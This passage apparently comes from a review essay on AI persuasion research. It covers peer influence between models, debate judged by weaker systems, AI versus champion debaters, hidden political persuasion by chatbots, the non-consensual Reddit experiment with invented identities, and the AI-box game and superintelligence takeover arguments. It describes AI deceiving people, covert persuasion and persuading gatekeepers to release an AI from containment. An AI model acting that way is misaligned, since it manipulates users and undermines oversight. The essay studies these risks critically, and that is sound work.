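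Roy suggests that the 7-billion model could follow a complicated argument but lacked the stable beliefs to resist it. This is close to McGuire's idea that people of middling ability can be the easiest to persuade. But four sizes from one family are weak evidence for a curve, and the other models don't fit it. Two of the three most resistant models had 8 billion parameters, almost the same as the most easily moved Qwen model, and the most easily moved model overall had only 3.8 billion. There was also no comparison with irrelevant text, so some models may just give less stable answers after any paragraph.

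Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, used a directional measure of influence. They had seven open models, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, sort short texts into two categories, for example sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. The researchers ran each step ten times. If a model called a text sarcastic in none of its first ten answers but in eight of the ten it gave after reading the other model's explanation, the influence score was 0.8.

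Most scores were above 0.5, so the models were easily influenced. The target again mattered more than the persuader, since susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 between models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. Confidence did not protect models from influence. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most easily influenced model on every task.

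Larger models' apparent advantage as persuaders came mainly from trials in which a model argued with a copy of itself. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones. The small model did clearly worse only in the Qwen family. Depending on the task, between 7% and 15% of exchanges backfired, leaving the target more confident in its original answer. Backfires were stronger when the persuader was a small model.

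Arguments still made a difference. In one test, the researchers swapped the explanations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the much larger Llama-70B, so that each model was shown its own reasoning as if it were the other's. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20B's reasoning, whichever model it was attributed to. So some models argue better than others, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it argues.

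Other work does find an effect of size. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o moved other models significantly further than smaller ones did. The larger models had also had the most extensive post-training, so size may not fully explain the difference. On the target's side, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Findings on size may disagree because studies compare different ranges of models. A small open model and a leading commercial one differ much more in ability than models with 7 and 14 billion parameters do.

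These results don't transfer easily to people. Roy's Qwen models date from early 2024 and were small even then. A "belief" in his thesis is the probability a model assigns to the next word, and he notes that small models often give contradictory answers when someone rephrases the question. Post-training also teaches assistants to take account of whatever the user writes, so a model that changes its answer may be following its training rather than weighing an argument. People have memories, reputations and interests that make them stick to an opinion. The finding that targets differ more than persuaders is worth testing on people, but experiments on models can't show that it holds for humans.

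### Debate before a weaker judge

Each target discussed so far heard only one side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone could still recognise it when each debater exposed the other's errors. If so, a large gap in ability between persuader and target would do less harm when equally capable persuaders opposed each other.

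The best-known support came from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. Their debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and had to quote it when arguing about what happened. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

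Much of debate's benefit in those experiments may have come from giving judges quotations from the hidden story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see the same information as the debaters, and judges who saw a debate no longer consistently did better than judges who answered alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer before the judge decided. The table's last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score (from 0 to 100) for telling right answers from wrong ones.

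| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

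The capability gap doesn't explain the programming results, since the critic helped in the pairing with a gap of 8.5 points but had no effect in the one with a gap of 13.2. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

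They also found that when a model defended its own answer unopposed, judges were more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Where the critic helped, it cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Rebuttals may matter more when researchers use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal brought accuracy with a weaker judge close to accuracy with a stronger judge and no extra rebuttal. But in that rebuttal the debater also used bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent, which are closer to pressure than to argument.

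A judge can also be too weak to benefit. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), the weakest judge couldn't tell four debaters apart, while the other judges ranked them in the same order despite very different abilities. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that measured how often weaker systems successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the stronger system improved.

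Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser arguing for the correct statement half the time, that share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

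This is weaker support for debate than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. That group also started well below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its average score, which was not true of the group with one adviser. The difference between the two groups' final scores is small enough that it could be due to chance.

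Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in small panels. When a panel's judges were all copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, even when the correct judges had been more confident. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

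## AI against expert human persuaders, in experiments and outside them

Studies up to mid-2025 found AI about as persuasive as people on average, but did not establish whether it could beat skilled persuaders with a strong reason to try. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

### Debaters, canvassers and the general public

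In the first three experiments, each target discussed one of ten positions on British policy with a person or an AI by text, and rated their agreement with it before and after. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell targets which kind of partner they had. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told all of them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments on model size.

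The researchers tried to give the best human persuaders a fair chance. One group was selected through a three-week knockout tournament that started with 1,154 members of the public. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten positions themselves. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

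| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

An analysis that pools the first two experiments gives AI a larger lead over the uncoached debaters, 6.0 pp instead of 4.6.

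The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had once raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Linch objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. Canvassers also normally work face to face, so they can't use some of their skills in a text chat.

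### What the better human persuaders had

The tournament winners were 2.5 percentage points more persuasive than random members of the public, but this probably had little to do with talent. If skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure for human persuaders in these experiments, even a perfect tournament would pick a top tenth only about 1.2 points better than average.

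A real tournament would do worse, because a single conversation is a very noisy test of a persuader. The winners each had about 13 conversations in the tournament. If factors other than the persuader's skill give targets' ratings a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 13 conversations has a standard error of about 4 points, several times larger than the differences in skill the tournament had to detect. The winners also had practice, four days' notice and much better pay than the random group, and these are more likely explanations.

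Experience didn't help much either. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, despite their thousands of conversations.

Coaching had a surprisingly small effect. The 43 debaters who returned for the second experiment spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the target, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were about a fifth longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but they became 1.0 pp more persuasive, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 pp to a gain of 2.5 pp.

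None of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating AI.

This doesn't show that no human could. The researchers note that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and that their persuaders were strangers to the targets. A friend or a family doctor might do much better. Speech and face-to-face contact might also favour human persuaders.

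### Intelligence or throughput?

The second experiment suggests that AI won because it writes far more than debaters in the same time, rather than because it is cleverer. When the researchers made AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to about 55 words, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 ± 1.6 percentage points).

The researchers think persuasion depends on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims and constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was also more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was, so the result does not simply reflect length.

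Targets' ratings fit this account. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

More claims could help for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular target. People might also take the peripheral route and treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

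But claim density doesn't fully explain the results. The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, so they must have gone from roughly 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. Constrained AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and still only tied with them. A rough calculation shows how much better it should have done. If

persuasive effect = a + b × log₂(claims),

then b is the gain from doubling the number of claims. Unconstrained AI beat the uncoached debaters by 6.0 pp with 37 claims to their 3, which gives b = 6.0 / log₂(37/3) ≈ 1.7 pp. Constrained AI should then have beaten the coached debaters by 1.7 × log₂(12/4.6) ≈ 2.3 pp. That is outside the margin of error of the actual result.

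People may have made up the difference in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure, such as choosing better arguments or having a more natural manner. Alternatively, AI may pack too much into a short message. In the researchers' statistical model, with constrained AI included, people were also 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI for a given number of claims, though this just missed statistical significance.

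The constraint cut both the AI's speed and the length of its replies, so their effects can't be separated. It also made the AI seem more human, which Tomaino (2026) suggests in *From People to Prompts* could matter in itself. In his team's studies, an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. If so, the unconstrained AI may have been more persuasive partly because people could tell it was an AI.

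Other evidence is against this. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued about immigration policy while presenting itself as either an AI or a human. It was equally persuasive either way.

Throughput is also partly a matter of intelligence, because writing 300 relevant words in a second on any of ten policy questions takes a great deal of knowledge and some skill at choosing what is relevant. A tiny model can write just as fast but persuades people much less. Still, this ability is not the deep understanding of the target that people tend to imagine when they worry about a superhuman manipulator. These experiments show no sign that AI argues better than a good debater when both write the same amount.

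A cleaner test would give a weak model and a strong one the same list of claims and the same limits on length and speed. If the strong model still persuaded people better, the difference would have to come from how it used the claims. Researchers could also let human debaters paste in prepared paragraphs, which would raise the humans' output instead of lowering the AI's. The 2026 experiments blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

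### Accuracy hardly mattered

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that true claims persuade better than false ones, as they should if claims persuade people by informing them. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion and the number of all claims explained 89%, although with only 13 groups that difference is weak evidence. Stronger evidence that accuracy mattered little is that targets could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with targets' impression that the persuader had lied or invented something.

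Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested accuracy more directly. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it.

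The truth had some advantages. Debunking produced large changes of mind more often than the false arguments did, and later corrections reversed the effect of those arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. The participants had no firm view on these topics, so the result may not extend to questions people already know the answer to. Among students who were confident in their answer to a physics puzzle, those who were right were harder to talk out of it than those who were wrong.

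### Who was easier to move, and for how long

AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups of targets, which the researchers defined using 14 characteristics.

Targets' prior knowledge of the issue made a small difference to AI's lead, which was 7.0 pp at one end of the range of knowledge and 5.4 pp at the other. Hackenburg and colleagues seem to list the lower quarter of the range first, as they do for starting opinions, so the lead was probably larger among people who knew less. That makes sense if AI's lead comes from supplying information, since a list of 37 claims contains less that is new to someone who already knows the subject. But even well-informed targets moved further when they talked to an AI than to a person. These figures measure AI's lead over people, not how persuadable the targets were in general.

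Starting opinion mattered more. The lead was 8.7 percentage points among people who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it.

In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 of the targets rated the same positions again.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
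| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (range 0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (range −1.1 to 1.9) |

AI was still ahead by 1.5 percentage points, so not all of its effect came from politeness or from people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but about 85% of that effect had disappeared. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

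The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions fade faster when people form them without much scrutiny. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI's effect might fade faster for this reason, because its long, quick messages leave little time to think of objections. It did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. This is only weak evidence that people thought carefully about what the AI wrote, because the remaining human effect is too close to zero for a useful comparison.

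### A secret experiment on Reddit

In all of these studies, people knew they were taking part in research. A 2025 experiment avoided that problem. Without asking anyone's permission, researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post comments from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users in changing minds.

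It did so partly by using accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

The ethical objection is that the forum's users agreed to argue with other people, not to take part in an experiment, and that some may have responded to an invented account of rape with sympathy or with their own experiences. Linch agrees that the study was arguably unethical but thinks this makes its results more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics either. He compares it with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, and suggests that cautious laboratory studies may understate what AI can do.

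That comparison is shaky because the contractors judged how persuasive the arguments seemed, while the Reddit result depended on users acknowledging that they had changed their minds. Chen and colleagues note that the two rarely go together. A percentile also doesn't show how far anyone moved. People who post on ChangeMyView are asking to hear the other side, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. The experiment is still a useful reminder that a manipulator can invent a life story as easily as a statistic. AI relied on information in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, so those experiments don't show how much a false identity adds.

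### Voters before an election

Opinions about a presidential candidate ought to be much harder to change than opinions about policy details. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this during real election campaigns in a study published in Nature in 2025. According to Smithsonian Magazine, about 2,300 people took part in the American portion a few months before the 2024 election. They rated how strongly they supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump out of 100 and explained their preference in writing. The researchers then gave the explanation to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates.

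According to AIhub, a website that covers AI research, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump. But in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

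Differences in the persuader's ability probably don't explain a range this wide. Most Americans had known about Trump for years and had firm opinions of him, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics policy. People's existing beliefs seem to have mattered more than the AI's skill at arguing.

As with policy arguments, the chatbots persuaded people largely by using facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, as Zaller's model predicts when a message reaches everybody.

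The elections were real, but the researchers recruited the voters and set up the conversations. Outside a study, most of these voters might never have had such a conversation.

### Seventy-three people out of eight thousand

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues describe paying for an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk about politics with a chatbot. The advert reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more. The journal Science reported the result in August 2026.

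The low response to the advert shows that a campaign can't easily buy these conversations in large numbers. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. But the response doesn't mean that 99% of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI. Most people scroll past most adverts, and someone who ignores one from a university may still ask a familiar chatbot about a candidate.

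They also estimate that a vote won through a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for a video advert. Simon repeats almost the same figures as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become, though he thinks winning people's attention is the harder problem. The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. A month after people saw them in a survey, both methods had shifted opinion by about 5 percentage points, but real viewers pay less attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advert's effect would remain. The typical answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%.

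They used the lowest figure for adverts but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. With the typical answer instead, an advert would move 0.7% of viewers. At their price of $50 per thousand viewings, a vote would then cost about $7, far less than with a chatbot. Chatbots may be cheaper than adverts or several times more expensive, and nobody has measured the real-world effects that would show which.

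People increasingly choose to ask chatbots political questions, which would remove the problem of reaching them. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were using AI for election information before the 2026 midterms, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and sometimes recommended candidates. In the last week of September 2026, however, elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. These small shares can still represent a lot of people because the total number of conversations is very large.

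### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that controls a popular chatbot could tell it to slip a political opinion into its ordinary answers, without needing to advertise for conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial chatbots, and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some people in those groups also had one openly persuasive conversation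 about basic income as part of a survey.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (could be zero) | 21 pp |
| Words about basic income per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |

The hidden arguments often did not reach their targets. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen a topic with many openings, and halfway through they added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings.

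Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a hidden argument because of the instructions was only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of exposure was only part of the problem. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, yet their views shifted no more. A passing mention in an answer about something else seems to persuade people much less than a conversation on the subject.

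Timing makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a hidden argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that forgetting explains part of the gap.

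Users who received the hidden treatment were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and these users trusted the chatbot and used it about as much as everyone else did. Differences that small might not deter a company from using hidden persuasion.

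A determined manipulator could probably do better, because the instructions were restrained, the model had no special post-training for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. But few people have firm views about basic income, so participants might have been harder to persuade on an established political issue.

### Is influence in the real world lagging behind?

Tadepalli and Linch both argue that AI has had much less influence outside experiments than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks mainly at the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, who did badly and fell short of their polls. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of those it contacted replied. Foreign propaganda has also had little success.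 None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to pay attention, may not care much about the topic, and trust the AI as a source by default.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar view using a wider definition of persuasion, which includes winning attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. His best guess is that AI, by that definition, falls between an average person and an average professional. He gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects on the world than to the experiments. This doesn't really contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested only short text conversations. An AI can be better than a world-champion debater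 at changing a stranger's mind in a 14-minute conversation and still be poor at getting the stranger to start one.

The election evidence is weaker than Tadepalli suggests. The failure of an AI-generated advert is little evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. The party that spent more may have lost for many other reasons, and might have lost by more without the adverts. The text-message campaign's effect would have been too small to see in the results even if the messages had worked perfectly. If everyone who replied had moved by the 13.9 pp that AI achieved in the experiments, the average voter contacted would have moved by about 0.24 pp (0.017 × 13.9). The low reply rate is good evidence that reach is a problem, but the election result adds almost nothing to that evidence.

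The bigger difficulty is that successful manipulation would be hard to detect. OpenAI's reports cover the operations it caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. People who change their minds after reading a convincing post by a fake account won't report it as AI persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists real cases, including extremist groups using AI to recruit and state-backed workers using it to build false identities, but adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

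Velez and colleagues' experiment helps with this problem because they knew who had received hidden persuasion. They could therefore measure success that would normally go unnoticed, and they found very little. Their result supports Tadepalli's conclusion better than anything in the election results does, at least for this restrained kind of manipulation.

But the experiment also shows how easily a small success could go unnoticed. Even with 2,566 people in the final comparison and a proper control group, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. An election has no control group, and polls in the key midterm races were off by about four points, so they wouldn't reliably reveal a one-point shift, even though it could decide a close race. Velez and colleagues suggest monitoring chatbots' answers instead of voters. Any hidden persuasion has to appear in those answers, so outside auditors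 could regularly ask the same questions and look for a sudden change. That would work for a widely used assistant, but not for private messages from an account that nobody knows is an AI.

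## Would a much larger gap in ability give control over beliefs?

AI systems beat champion debaters by a few percentage points in short text conversations, and most of the effect had faded months later. Some people expect much more capable systems to make almost anyone believe almost anything. No such system exists to test, so the debate has relied on role-playing games, analogies with animals and, more usefully, a mathematical model of the best possible persuader.

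### The argument for control

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski summarises it critically in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself far beyond human ability. It then understands people's emotions and reasoning so well that it can talk them into connecting it to the internet or giving it access to factories. The premises are roughly these:

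1. AI systems can become far more able than any person.
2. A system that able could predict how a particular person would respond to anything it might write.
3. For almost any person and any belief, some message or conversation would produce that belief.
4. The person would keep reading long enough for it to work.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which doesn't follow from the second. For example, an AI might predict perfectly that someone will refuse whatever it writes.

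In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Tadepalli quotes him. This prediction doesn't fit well with the argument that a much larger gap in ability would give control over beliefs, though people often cite it in support. If AI can become superhuman at persuasion before it is superhuman at general intelligence, then persuasion is partly a separate skill, and a large gap in general ability isn't what produces superhuman persuasion.

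Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, makes a more modest case that doesn't need the third premise. Linch argues that AI persuasion is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it, and that it would be a key ability in many of the likeliest routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could leave people with false beliefs, or fix in place preferences that they would have dropped after more thought. (Linch has since come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.)

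Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best humans in several important ways, such as being a better politician than Bill Clinton or a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. A persuader could meet this standard without messages that hijack the mind as a hacker's exploit hijacks a program, and would still be far from controlling people's beliefs. Clinton won the presidency in 1992 with 43% of the vote, so a politician could be much better than him and still fail to persuade many people.

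### A person playing an AI

In 2002 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play the part of a dangerous AI, to show that it would persuade its makers to let it out of a sealed computer even if it could only exchange text with them. People had kept telling him that such an AI could be safely contained this way.

In the AI-box game, one player acts as an AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They chat by text for at least two hours. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

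Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He had promised to pay them $10 and $20, respectively, if they kept him in, but both let him out. Yudkowsky (2008) reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played three more games against people who had offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has said of his method only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

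Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports a win in each role, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another release. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player failed after two hours and twenty minutes against a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy and kept leaving to consult imaginary colleagues. During the game, that gatekeeper gave the fictional AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, but still won because only a deliberate release counts under Yudkowsky's rules.

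These games are very weak evidence about superhuman persuasion. Three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The drop from two wins out of two at low stakes to one out of three at high stakes could easily be due to chance. Yudkowsky chose his early opponents from people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which selects for confidence but not necessarily for resistance to persuasion. Nobody measured either player's ability. Releasing an imaginary AI also harms no one, and a gatekeeper might have thought an AI win would usefully warn people about the danger.

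Nobody can check any of this without the missing transcripts. Yudkowsky kept them secret because readers would otherwise say they would never have fallen for it. That is a fair point, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning what worked. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The best argument for taking the games seriously is that a human persuader won some of them. If someone with an ordinary advantage in ability, or none, can talk a determined person out of a decision, a much more able AI should manage it more often. I think these wins refute the claim that nobody could ever be persuaded in this way, though fraud had already refuted it. The rules also remove the best defences against fraud, since the gatekeeper can't leave, sleep on it or ask a friend.

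### Cats and self-interest

Cegłowski disputes the argument for control with a thought experiment. Suppose Stephen Hawking wanted to get his cat into a carrier. He could study the cat's behaviour for years, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he couldn't talk it into going. In a second version, Albert Einstein is strong enough to grab the cat, but then his intelligence hardly matters. Cegłowski adds that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

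The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Someone can therefore persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. For example, a disembodied AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there.

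This seems right about cats, because a cat can't take in Hawking's message at all. An AI trained on human writing doesn't have that problem, and it could probably avoid the comprehension penalty that very intelligent leaders may suffer. But a shared language makes persuasion possible without guaranteeing it. A parent who shares a language with a three-year-old can still fail to persuade the child to eat broccoli, because the child wants something else.

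In its reply, MIRI also shifts from beliefs to power. It argues that repeated conflict favours the more intelligent side, since people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. The rats did not have to believe anything for these methods to work, and hiring someone doesn't require much change of belief either. A very able AI might therefore achieve its goals without being especially persuasive. That is a reason to worry about the capability gap, but it isn't evidence that the gap gives control over beliefs.

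In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in most persuasion experiments, participants lose little or nothing by being persuaded. Someone who moves an opinion slider from 50 to 65 after a chat about housing policy has given up nothing, and many people make small gifts to charity anyway.

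One reply is that a persuader rarely has to ask for a sacrifice. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. A very intelligent AI could be better than any human at spotting actions that benefit both the target and itself. Binder compares this to a trader who profits by making it easier for other people to buy and sell. This honest persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could be, and lies would add to it.

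Binder's argument is good, but the influence it describes is limited. An honest persuader can only lead people to outcomes that serve both their interests and its own. Those outcomes could still be bad for everyone else, as when a bribe benefits both the person paying and the official.

The stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people act against their interests when they are wrong about what those interests are. People who send money to a fake investment scheme don't think they are sacrificing anything. In the shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an AI with a hidden goal steered many people to harmful purchases, though the purchases were imaginary. So self-interest protects people only as far as they can tell who is deceiving them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right that AI won't deceive people much better than a trained fraudster does.

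### The best possible prosecutor

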